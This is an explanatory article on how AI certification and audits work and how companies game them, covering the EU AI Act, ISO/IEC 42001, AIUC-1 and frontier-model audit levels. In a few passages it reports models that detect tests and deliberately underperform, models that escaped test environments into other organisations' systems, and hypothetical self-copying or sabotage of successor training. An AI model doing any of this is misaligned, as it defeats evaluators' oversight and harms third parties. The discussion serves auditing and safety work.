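# Certification of AI systems and how it is gamed

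## What an AI certificate claims and how it can mislead

In AI certification, an outside body examines an AI system or the company behind it and formally states that it meets a set of requirements. The statement is for people who must make decisions about the system but cannot look inside it, such as hospitals choosing software, insurers and regulators. Independent laboratories have tested electrical goods for decades, and outside accountants have long audited listed companies. AI certification is newer, but it has the same weakness as these older checks, because an unsafe system can still earn a certificate. This can happen when the certifier makes a mistake or when the company games the check, meaning that it improves its result without improving the property being checked.

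### From requirement to certificate

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from the two organisations central to international standard-setting. Its broadest term, conformity assessment, means any demonstration that something meets specified requirements. Certification is one form of conformity assessment. An invented case illustrates its steps.

A company sells a chatbot that advises patients on whether to see a doctor. A standard-setter requires the chatbot to send users with heart attack symptoms to the emergency services in at least 99 of 100 test conversations. A certifier, the body that examines the evidence and issues the certificate, chooses the conversations, runs them and reads the company's safety records. Someone then reviews whether this evidence was suitable and adequate, and someone decides whether it shows that the chatbot meets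 the requirement. Finally, the certifier issues its statement. ISO/IEC defines the gathering of evidence, the review, the decision and the statement as separate steps. A fault in any one of them can make the certificate unreliable, even if the others are done correctly.

The company is the auditee, and the hospital that buys the chatbot because of the certificate is the relying party. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, formally recognises certifiers as competent and impartial. A certifier will typically need this recognition to offer legitimate certificates, according to *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by the Certification Working Group, an expert group set up by the University of Toronto, the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum. One organisation can also examine a system while another certifies it. In *AI Certification*,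 Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) give the example of a consulting firm that assesses a system and a government agency that then issues the certificate.

Every certificate has a scope, which is the set of systems, versions, uses and risks it covers. The chatbot's certificate might cover only version 3, used in English by adults. After issuing a certificate, the certifier can repeat its checks at intervals, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

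Who does the checking matters as much as what they check. When the company tests its own chatbot, that is a first-party check, even if it hires a consultant who works under its control. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as the hospital running its own trial before purchase or a regulator inspecting on behalf of consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. In ISO/IEC's terms, only a third party's statement counts as certification, and a company's statement about itself is a declaration. Many people, including Cihon and colleagues, call such a declaration "self-certification".

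An audit is an independent examination of evidence against stated criteria, and a certificate is one possible result. Others are a list of failings or a confidential report to the board. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) divides audits into verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true (such as how much computing power a company used in training), and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. A certificate reduces all of this to a yes, and the public tends to read more into it than the auditor meant. Accountants call this problem the "expectations gap". People believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but the auditor's mandate is more modest. According to ISO/IEC's glossary, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

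### Why certificates exist, and why a false one is valuable

A buyer can see how fast a chatbot answers and what it costs, but safety is harder to see. Cihon and colleagues distinguish credence attributes from Potemkin attributes. Outsiders can detect credence attributes, such as a tendency to treat one group of patients worse than another, only through repeated observation or at great cost. They cannot detect Potemkin attributes, such as how thoroughly a company tested its system before release, without inside information.

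In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain what happens to a market when buyers cannot judge quality. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only the price of an average car. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, so the average quality falls, and the price falls with it. Brundage and colleagues expect the same to happen with frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability, because a careful developer bears the cost of safety while a less cautious one spends less and makes similar claims. Professional investors seem little better placed than ordinary buyers to judge quality. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which argues for certification, cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. In that survey, 73% thought that companies with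 stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues doubt that companies will solve the problem by publishing what they know, though in principle they could. Their reason is that a company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, litigants and competitors, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids that exposure. Buyers also have little reason to believe disclosures that nobody has verified.

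Some experimental evidence suggests that even an incomplete label helps. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants worked through tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews, and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, which stood for how well it would generalise. Participants who saw neither score used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Showing participants only the accuracy score improved their choices enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons, although the benefit shrank once lemons dominated the pool and the score could not rule out a lemon that looked accurate. Even participants who saw both scores delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

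The labels in that experiment were accurate. In a real market, buyers' inability to judge safety for themselves makes labels useful, but it also gives sellers a reason to interfere with them. A false pass, which is a certificate for a system that lacks the certified property, earns its holder the same trust as a safe competitor without the expense of being safe. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studies the privacy and safety seals that websites display, and cites earlier work in which merchants with seals charged higher prices without losing customers. A website can measure what its seal is worth by showing it to some visitors and hiding it from others.

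Unfounded certificates also harm honest companies. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by RTAU, the British government's AI assurance team, warns that they undermine trust in sound certificates. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which examines the European Union's cybersecurity rules for products, goes further and calls a false official mark an active harm, because the state itself is then vouching for a bad product.

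### Where the chain breaks

Exploits are easiest to sort by the link in the chain that they attack, because the repair usually belongs at the same link.

- Scope: the company submits something narrower than what people use, for instance a bare model when customers get a product that can also browse the web and run programs. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting mistake an abstraction error, a conclusion about the whole drawn from a part. Readers can also make this mistake unaided. The Certification Working Group notes that people often take a certificate for a company's management procedures as a certificate for its product.
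- Certifier: the company looks for a lenient one, or the certifier goes easy on a client it would like to keep. Competition among certifiers can then become what RTAU calls a "race to the bottom".
- Test: a published measure becomes a target. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, consider a platform that a regulator judges by a score for harmful recommendations. The platform can swap a video's thumbnail or caption for one that the scoring software rates as milder, and go on showing children the same video. Their analysis deliberately leaves out several other threats, among them bargaining over the audit's rules and tampering with the labels that mark content as harmful.
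- Access: many auditors have only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and see outputs and nothing more. According to Brundage and colleagues this was still the position of most outside evaluators at the end of 2025. Such an auditor has no direct way to confirm that the answers come from the system that users get.
- The model's own behaviour: some models can tell that they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and may act differently when they are. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists as one form of evaluation gaming a model that deliberately underperforms, so as to avoid the restrictions that a high score would trigger. In this case the developer may be as deceived as the certifier.
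- Technical proof: cryptography can replace some of the trust in an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. The proof can be flawless and the statement beside the point, as when it concerns a model that the company no longer runs.
- Time: the system changes after the examination. An accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues warn, and RTAU adds an awkward trade-off: the more detailed a certificate is, the sooner it tends to go out of date. The product need not change at all. *Certifying Ghosts* argues that AI agents have made attackers so much more capable that a correctly run procedure can now certify as secure a product that is not.

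### Fraud, optimisation and error

Any of these links can fail through fraud, legal optimisation for the test, or an honest mistake. Suppose the medical chatbot passes its heart-attack test and then misses heart attacks in use. Perhaps the company recognised the certifier's queries and sent them to a different, more careful model. Perhaps it trained the chatbot on the published test conversations until it passed, which broke no rule. Or perhaps the test conversations were all written in tidy, complete sentences, and nobody noticed that frightened people write differently.

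Preventing fraud requires penalties and evidence that the company does not control. Fraud is also the hardest of the three to rule out. Brundage and colleagues propose that only the most demanding level of audit could rule out serious deception, and in January 2026 they judged that level not yet feasible. Penalties do little about legal optimisation, because the company did what the rules rewarded, so whoever runs the scheme has to change the test or the requirement.

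Cihon and colleagues draw a different distinction. In symbol-substance decoupling, the certificate is inaccurate because the system does not meet the criteria. In means-ends decoupling, the system meets the criteria, but doing so does not achieve what the scheme's designers wanted. Fraud produces inaccurate certificates, while legal optimisation often produces accurate ones that are no use to the hospital. A certifier will not catch these accurate but useless certificates by checking more strictly against the same criteria.

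Honest error calls for better measurement, but some of it will survive any improvement. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of AI agents and the rules for giving them access, sets this out in a little algebra. Let K be an agent's true risk and L the highest risk allowed. The certifier cannot see K. It sees z = K + ε, where ε is a random measurement error with distribution function F. If the certifier grants certification only to agents whose measured risk will stay within the limit with probability at least p, an agent qualifies when

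K ≤ L − F⁻¹(p).

If the limit were 50 points, the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, and p were 95%, an agent's true risk would have to be about 42 or lower. Requiring more confidence therefore tightens the standard in practice, which disadvantages agents whose true risk is between 42 and 50. Because noise still makes some false passes unavoidable, the paper concludes that a scheme also needs monitoring, liability and suspension rules after a certificate is issued.

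### What a pass is worth

How much should a relying party believe after seeing a certificate? Edelman answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)].

It follows that a certificate raises a rational buyer's confidence only if safe systems receive it more often than unsafe ones do.

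An example with invented numbers shows how much gaming can reduce a certificate's value. Suppose that 70% of applicants are safe, and that the test passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. If half of the unsafe applicants then game the test and 90% of those pass, while the other half still pass 10% of the time, the overall pass rate for unsafe systems rises from 10% to 50%.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Nobody games | Half of the unsafe applicants game |
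|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 665 | 665 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 30 | 150 |
| All passes | 695 | 815 |
| Chance that a system with a pass is safe | about 96% | about 82% |

The number of false passes has risen fivefold, but the certifier sees only that the pass rate has risen from about 70% to about 82%, which could also happen if the industry were getting safer. The reliability of a pass depends almost entirely on how often unsafe systems pass. Making the test more accurate for safe systems would not help much, because even if all 700 of them passed, the chance that a passing system was safe would still be only about 82%.

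The calculation assumes that the mix of applicants stays the same, which favors the certificate. An easy certificate attracts companies that need it to hide safety problems, an effect economists call adverse selection. If 70% of all systems on the market are safe but only half of those submitted for certification are, then with the same amount of gaming, a certified system has about a 66% chance of being safe. A system picked at random from the whole market has a 70% chance.

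Edelman found something close to this among real websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman sat. Its software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had first had to change something. Neither point settles the matter, since neither shows how certified sites compared with the others. A better defence is that SiteAdvisor's tests matched TRUSTe's rules imperfectly, as Edelman admits.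 For example, a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. That would make part of the gap a fault in the criteria, though the distinction is unlikely to matter to users who receive the emails. The effect is not inevitable, since BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did carry positive if limited information about a site's trustworthiness.

Edelman argues that worthless seals survive because some users never learn to ignore them and others learn slowly. If all buyers eventually ignored a worthless seal, no company would pay for one. A certifier whose first clients are trustworthy earns a good reputation, and less trustworthy companies can profit from that reputation until it fades.

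## Certifying a product or a management system

The first choice in any certification scheme is whether to certify a product, such as version 3 of the medical chatbot, or a management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company develops and supervises its AI. A product certificate supports a claim about how the chatbot behaves. A management certificate supports a claim about how the company works, but a company with orderly procedures can still release a bad chatbot.

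### Who checks a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires conformity assessment for the AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These fall into two groups. The first is AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, which older safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. An AI system belongs to this group if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product requires a third-party assessment. The second group is sensitive uses in the eight areas of Annex III, which include biometrics, education, hiring and the courts.

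*Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, determines who does the checking. The European Union rewrote its rule for products in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The company that puts a system on the market, known as the provider, now faces one of these routes:

- Annex III uses other than biometrics: the provider assesses its own system, a procedure called internal control. It checks its quality management system and its technical documentation against the Act, and no outside body takes part.
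- Biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition: the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied official standards or, where these exist, substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, which is a certifier that a national authority has designated for this work. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.
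- AI in Annex I products: the provider follows the procedure in the product law, so a medical device's usual notified body examines the AI along with the rest of the device. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying standards. The manufacturer keeps that option, provided that it also applies standards or specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for the AI system.

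A company whose software ranks job applicants will therefore assess itself. ISO/IEC calls the result a declaration, not a certificate. So far, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, but the Commission can extend this to other Annex III uses after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies are available.

The amendment also stops some companies from choosing their own certifier. If a company builds both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, and the system needs outside assessment, the company generally applies to the Commission. The Commission then assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, but the company still pays. The rule does not cover Annex I products.

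None of these routes is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but standards and national authorities were behind schedule, so the European Union postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. It also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

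### What a notified body examines

A notified body assesses both the management system and the product. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it first assesses the provider's quality management system for designing, developing and testing AI, then examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system. Until 2026 the product route included only the second step. An amendment that year added the first step and its follow-up audits.

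The order in which a notified body can obtain evidence matters for gaming. The body starts with the provider's documents. The provider must give it full access to the training, validation and testing data where the body's task requires it. The body may ask for more evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, only by making a reasoned request after exhausting all other reasonable means of verification.

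If the system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states the conclusions and any conditions. The notified body can lawfully do this without running the system itself if it is satisfied with the provider's tests. After certification, it audits the provider's quality management system periodically and may carry out further tests. The provider must tell the notified body about changes that could affect compliance, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

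### How a standard becomes proof of compliance

The Act states its requirements in broad terms. For example, a high-risk system needs an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act gives no percentage. Technical standards are supposed to turn such phrases into criteria an examiner can check. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission then reviews whether a finished standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal, and this gives it a "presumption of conformity", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities will then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the standard omits something, every assessment that relies on it may therefore omit it too.

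The first standard to reach this stage, EN 18286, specifies how an organisation that provides AI systems should set up and maintain a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. Standards for the AI systems themselves are further behind. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), to their members for comment in May 2026. The draft on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, went out the same month, with publication planned for January 2027. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published AI standards, including one on the competence of professional AI ethicists, and 35 in development.

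Because of this order, providers of biometric systems would have needed a notified body if the rules had applied in December 2026. The option of internal control depends on standards for the system, covering matters such as risk management and cybersecurity, which EN 18286 does not supply. Once the missing standards arrive, providers that apply them in full can assess themselves, so more complete standards will reduce outside checking.

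Haste could also affect the quality of the standards. Normally a draft goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the vote on delayed AI standards if the enquiry went well. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. The first edition could therefore contain known weaknesses, and providers could rely on it if the Commission accepted it. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and the Commission's review remains as a safeguard. Outsiders may find this process hard to follow. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, pressed the Commission to be more open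 about how these standards are developed.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

Separately from EU law, a company can seek a voluntary certificate for how it manages AI under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. The company sets policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and audits itself, and an outside certifier checks that these arrangements exist and work. The standard applies to organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems, so both the company that made the medical chatbot and the hospital that buys it could hold a certificate.

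The standard does not set a pass mark for the chatbot, such as the 99 out of 100 in the earlier heart attack test. Under a management standard, the company could set its own target at 90, record its reasons, reach the target and keep its certificate. The Certification Working Group argued that early management standards for AI in general had this problem, because they standardised how an organisation makes and carries out decisions without settling whether the aim was safety, efficiency or profit. The group thought governments, rather than standards bodies, should settle that question.

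ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard for certifiers that ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. According to the IEC (2025), ISO's partner organisation for electrical and electronic standards, the additions support the competence, consistency and reliability of these bodies. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, explains that a new certification market needs specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff. Better auditors will make an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate more trustworthy as a statement about management, but it will still not certify the chatbot itself.

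### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying a product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as sending emails or changing records. It covers risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack the agent. A sales listing by Cabahu, a firm that helps companies prepare for certification, gives the total as 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Once a year, an auditor reviews the company's operational controls and the agent undergoes technical tests, which then continue at least quarterly. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, which advertises the British body's own version of the service, describes a structured audit combined with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make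 the agent misbehave.

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the criteria, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents that pass. He compares this with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if certified agents caused harm. But an insurer with low payout limits or a long list of exclusions would lose less, and so have less reason to be strict.

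Many business customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Companies often advertise the report as a certification, although it is an opinion. SOC 2 does not cover the agent-specific risks in AIUC-1. A medical chatbot could run on well-protected servers, with careful control over which employees can read patients' messages, and still give dangerous advice.

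In 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would offer SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the pairing promising because it combines established auditing practice with quarterly technical tests. Desai has a commercial interest as the head of Schellman, which sells such assessments and was the first auditor AIUC accredited. The pairing does fill a gap on each side, because SOC 2 lacks tests of the agent and AIUC-1 lacks an established outside body behind its criteria. But each part's other weaknesses remain. For example, a company could still choose a harmless agent for the AIUC-1 assessment.

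| Scheme | Object | Criteria | Main evidence | Does anyone test the system itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU internal control | A high-risk system and its provider's quality management | AI Act, usually through standards | The provider's own documents and tests | Only the provider |
| EU notified body (Annex VII) | The same | The same | Documents first, then data and further tests | The provider, and the notified body if those tests do not satisfy it |
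| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, records and practices | The certificate does not depend on it |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls | AICPA criteria | An accountant's examination of the controls | No tests of agent behaviour |
| AIUC-1 | An agent that the company selects, and the controls around it | AIUC's requirements | Technical tests, operational review and documents | Yes, at least quarterly |

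### When a management certificate stands in for a safe product

A company can mislead buyers with a true statement about its management certificate. If it prints "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a chatbot's web page, a hospital's purchasing department may assume that someone has tested the chatbot. Similar confusion can arise with EN 18286, which supports a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only for a company's quality management. CEN and CENELEC introduced the standard with the words "This standard changes everything", and a company that follows it may be tempted to call its product compliant with the Act.

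ISO/IEC 17021-1 already forbids using a management system mark on a product, or in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. This rule is harder to apply to software, which has no packaging, so a scheme for AI should explicitly apply it to product pages, app stores and sales presentations. The mark can also state what was certified, for instance "AI management system certified; no product tested". Buyers can protect themselves by asking for evidence about both the product and the management system. Zeltser advises customers of a company with an AIUC-1 certificate to check whether it also holds ISO/IEC 42001, and the same advice applies in reverse. The Certification Working Group recommends making joint certification possible, which would spare companies some duplicate work.

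### Leaving the risky uses out

Even a real product certificate can cover the wrong part of the product. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which of its agents to submit. It can also choose the tools, data and setting that the audit covers. It could submit an agent that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the one that can issue refunds.

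A little arithmetic shows how much this can hide. Let s be the share of real use that falls within the certificate's scope, and let f₁ and f₂ be the failure rates inside and outside it. The failure rate that users experience is

f = s × f₁ + (1 − s) × f₂.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the medical chatbot's certificate covers only adults writing in English, who account for 60% of its conversations. The chatbot fails in 1% of those conversations and 12% of the others, so it fails in 5.4% overall, more than five times the certified rate. The certificate rewards the company for reducing failures within its scope, but eliminating all of them would lower the overall rate only to 4.8%, because most failures occur outside that scope.

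Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to distrust a scope described only as "the agent". Desai likewise wants reports to state what the assessors excluded. A scheme can also require the certificate to give s, the share of actual use it covers, based on usage records that the certifier has checked. It can also include every function that customers can switch on in the scope by default. The company would then have to justify each exclusion, and the exclusions would appear on the certificate's first page.

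Supply chains complicate certification, because the chatbot may run on another company's model. The Certification Working Group observed in 2024 that AI lacked an agreed division of responsibilities, so an auditor might not know which supplier could support a given claim. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act addresses part of this problem. A supplier of a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the provider. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must help, for instance by supplying documentation and disclosing known failures.

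The original provider is exempt from that last duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can do with one sentence in its terms of use. The restriction is reasonable when customers respect it, but if they ignore it, whoever must certify the new system is left without the evidence. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking whether the original provider knew about the forbidden use, earned money from it and did anything to stop it.

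### Staying below the high-risk line

A company can avoid assessment altogether if its system does not count as high-risk. The maker of the medical chatbot could market it as a source of general health information and argue that it is not a medical device. If the argument succeeds, the chatbot does not need assessment as a product, even though patients with chest pain will ask it the same questions.

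The European Union narrowed the product category in 2026 because it considered the old definition of a safety component too unclear and likely to cover too much. A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose, as defined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety do not qualify. On its own, this test would let a provider choose its classification by how it words the manual. The amendment closes most of that gap by also counting any system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component, whatever its stated purpose. This second test is better because an inspector can examine the consequences of failure without relying on the provider's description. However, the provider still applies it first, and an error may go unnoticed until something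 fails.

Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III is exempt from the high-risk rules if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm. The provider decides this for itself, documents its assessment and registers the system in an EU database. The amendment kept the registration but deleted two items from the form, including the short summary of the provider's reasons. The full assessment stays with the provider unless a national authority asks for it. The exemption matters even for hiring software, which no outsider would have checked anyway, because the provider also avoids the duties that internal control is supposed to verify.

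Clearer boundaries would reduce honest mistakes. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, which also cover the role of human oversight. Deliberate misclassification needs a different remedy, since a company that wants to avoid a stricter classification can study the guidelines too. Authorities could request a random sample of the assessments each year and publish how many they overturned. A provider would then face some risk of review even if nobody complained. Publishing the reasons again would let competitors and researchers do some of the checking for free.

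A provider can also avoid certification by lawfully putting one unit of a system on the market before the high-risk rules apply to it. It may then keep supplying the same type and model without certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. The rule spares manufacturers from certifying old designs again, but it also gives them a reason to launch shortly before the deadline. Whether software that changes every few weeks keeps the exemption will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

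### Documents in place of behaviour

A certifier may examine the right system in its full scope and still review only documents. The AI Act's procedure permits this when the provider's own tests appear adequate. AIUC-1 includes technical tests, but Zeltser notes that documentation alone can satisfy some controls in its safety and society categories, which depend on judgement. A buyer who has heard about the tests might expect them most in those categories.

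Documents are still worth reading. They can reveal where the training data came from or which tests the company abandoned, which conversations with the chatbot would not show. They are also cheaper to examine, and reading them puts fewer trade secrets at risk. But a company can improve its documents without improving its product. For example, a written procedure for handling reports of self-harm does not show whether the chatbot follows it. Finding that out requires testing the chatbot in conversation.

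A scheme can specify in advance what evidence each requirement needs. For requirements about conduct within the company, such as who may approve a release, records and interviews may be enough. Requirements about what the system does should be tested on the version that customers use, and the certifier should run at least some of those tests itself. The certificate can then show which requirements were checked through records or interviews and which were tested. For AIUC-1, Zeltser advises buyers to look at the testing behind the safety and society controls and to request the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

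### The case for certifying the process

Despite these weaknesses, certifying a management system has advantages over certifying a product. A product certificate applies to one version, which the company may replace within weeks, while a sound process for testing and correcting releases carries over to the next version. A single assessment of a management system can also cover several products. Under Annex VII, for example, one approved quality management system can cover a whole list of AI systems.

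The range of possible uses is another reason to certify the management system. A certifier can test a system that reads chest X-rays on a representative set of X-rays, but nobody can list everything that people will ask of a general-purpose agent. How quickly the company notices and repairs unexpected failures may therefore matter more than the agent's score on any fixed test, and a certifier can learn that only by examining the company. The Certification Working Group cites IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical systems, as a precedent. The group says such standards have long delivered good results through structured risk assessment, even when some of the dangers were unknown in advance. The comparison is limited because engineers can usually specify what safety-critical software should do much more precisely than what a chatbot should say.

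The group also argues that frameworks for process certification already exist, and that waiting for perfect ones would forgo much of their value. This is persuasive as long as the certificate does not overstate what the audit found. The argument would be stronger if process audits started from outcomes. An auditor could take a sample of the chatbot's real failures from complaints and incident logs, and trace each one through the company: when someone noticed it, who decided what to do, and whether the repaired version still makes the same mistake. A company with excellent manuals but no working process would struggle to pass such an audit.

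## Auditing a company that builds frontier models

An auditor who traces a chatbot's failures back through the company sees only the problems that reached users. But a company that builds frontier models can do serious harm before releasing a model. It may run a new model internally for months, have it stolen, or overrule its safety team to meet a release deadline. Outside auditors can check for these problems only if they have access inside the company, which some developers began to grant in 2026.

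### What a test of the released model misses

Until recently, outside evaluators often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. The organisation, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives the example of a model with goals its developer did not intend. Long before release, such a model might run unauthorised copies of itself within the company or interfere with its successor's training. Much also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs.

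Several incidents in 2026 support this argument. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The best known is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research says testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

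To judge a company by its released model alone would be an abstraction error, which Brundage and colleagues say can arise in at least four ways:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved model. A developer has many others, including research models, special versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.
- The company changes the settings. A model can become more dangerous without any retraining if the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter.
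- Safe parts form an unsafe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat, yet help with it when other software divides the task into small steps.
- The company guards the wrong door. It may protect its public service well and its model's weights, or parameters, badly. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's filters.

As a remedy, the paper proposes examining models together with their surrounding software, computing hardware, and governance. Governance covers who makes safety decisions and what pressures they face. It affects how far an auditor can trust everything else. For example, a risk assessment is less trustworthy if its author needed the release to go ahead.

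### Four categories of risk

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or the development of biological weapons;
- unintended behaviour, from deleting important files to escaping human control;
- information security, including theft of model weights, leaks of user data and sabotage of the models;
- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the encouragement of self-harm.

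They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The categories covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. The list leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI. An incident database is a poor guide to catastrophes that have not happened yet, although the categories include several of them.

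Existing rules cover the list unevenly. In the paper's comparison, company safety policies fully cover only information security. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two earlier laws on frontier AI, also cover misuse and unintended behaviour only in part, and they leave out social phenomena. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers everything on the list except social phenomena. An auditor who checks a company only against its own policy could therefore report full compliance without asking whether the company's chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it. This is why Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to apply the law and the industry's best practice.

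### The AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. To show the difference, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means the auditor has checked more and assumed less. It does not mean the company is safer, since a thorough audit can show with high confidence that a company's safeguards are bad.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
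|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; safety documents, incident records and staff across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
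| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models; training data, records of computing use, and any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

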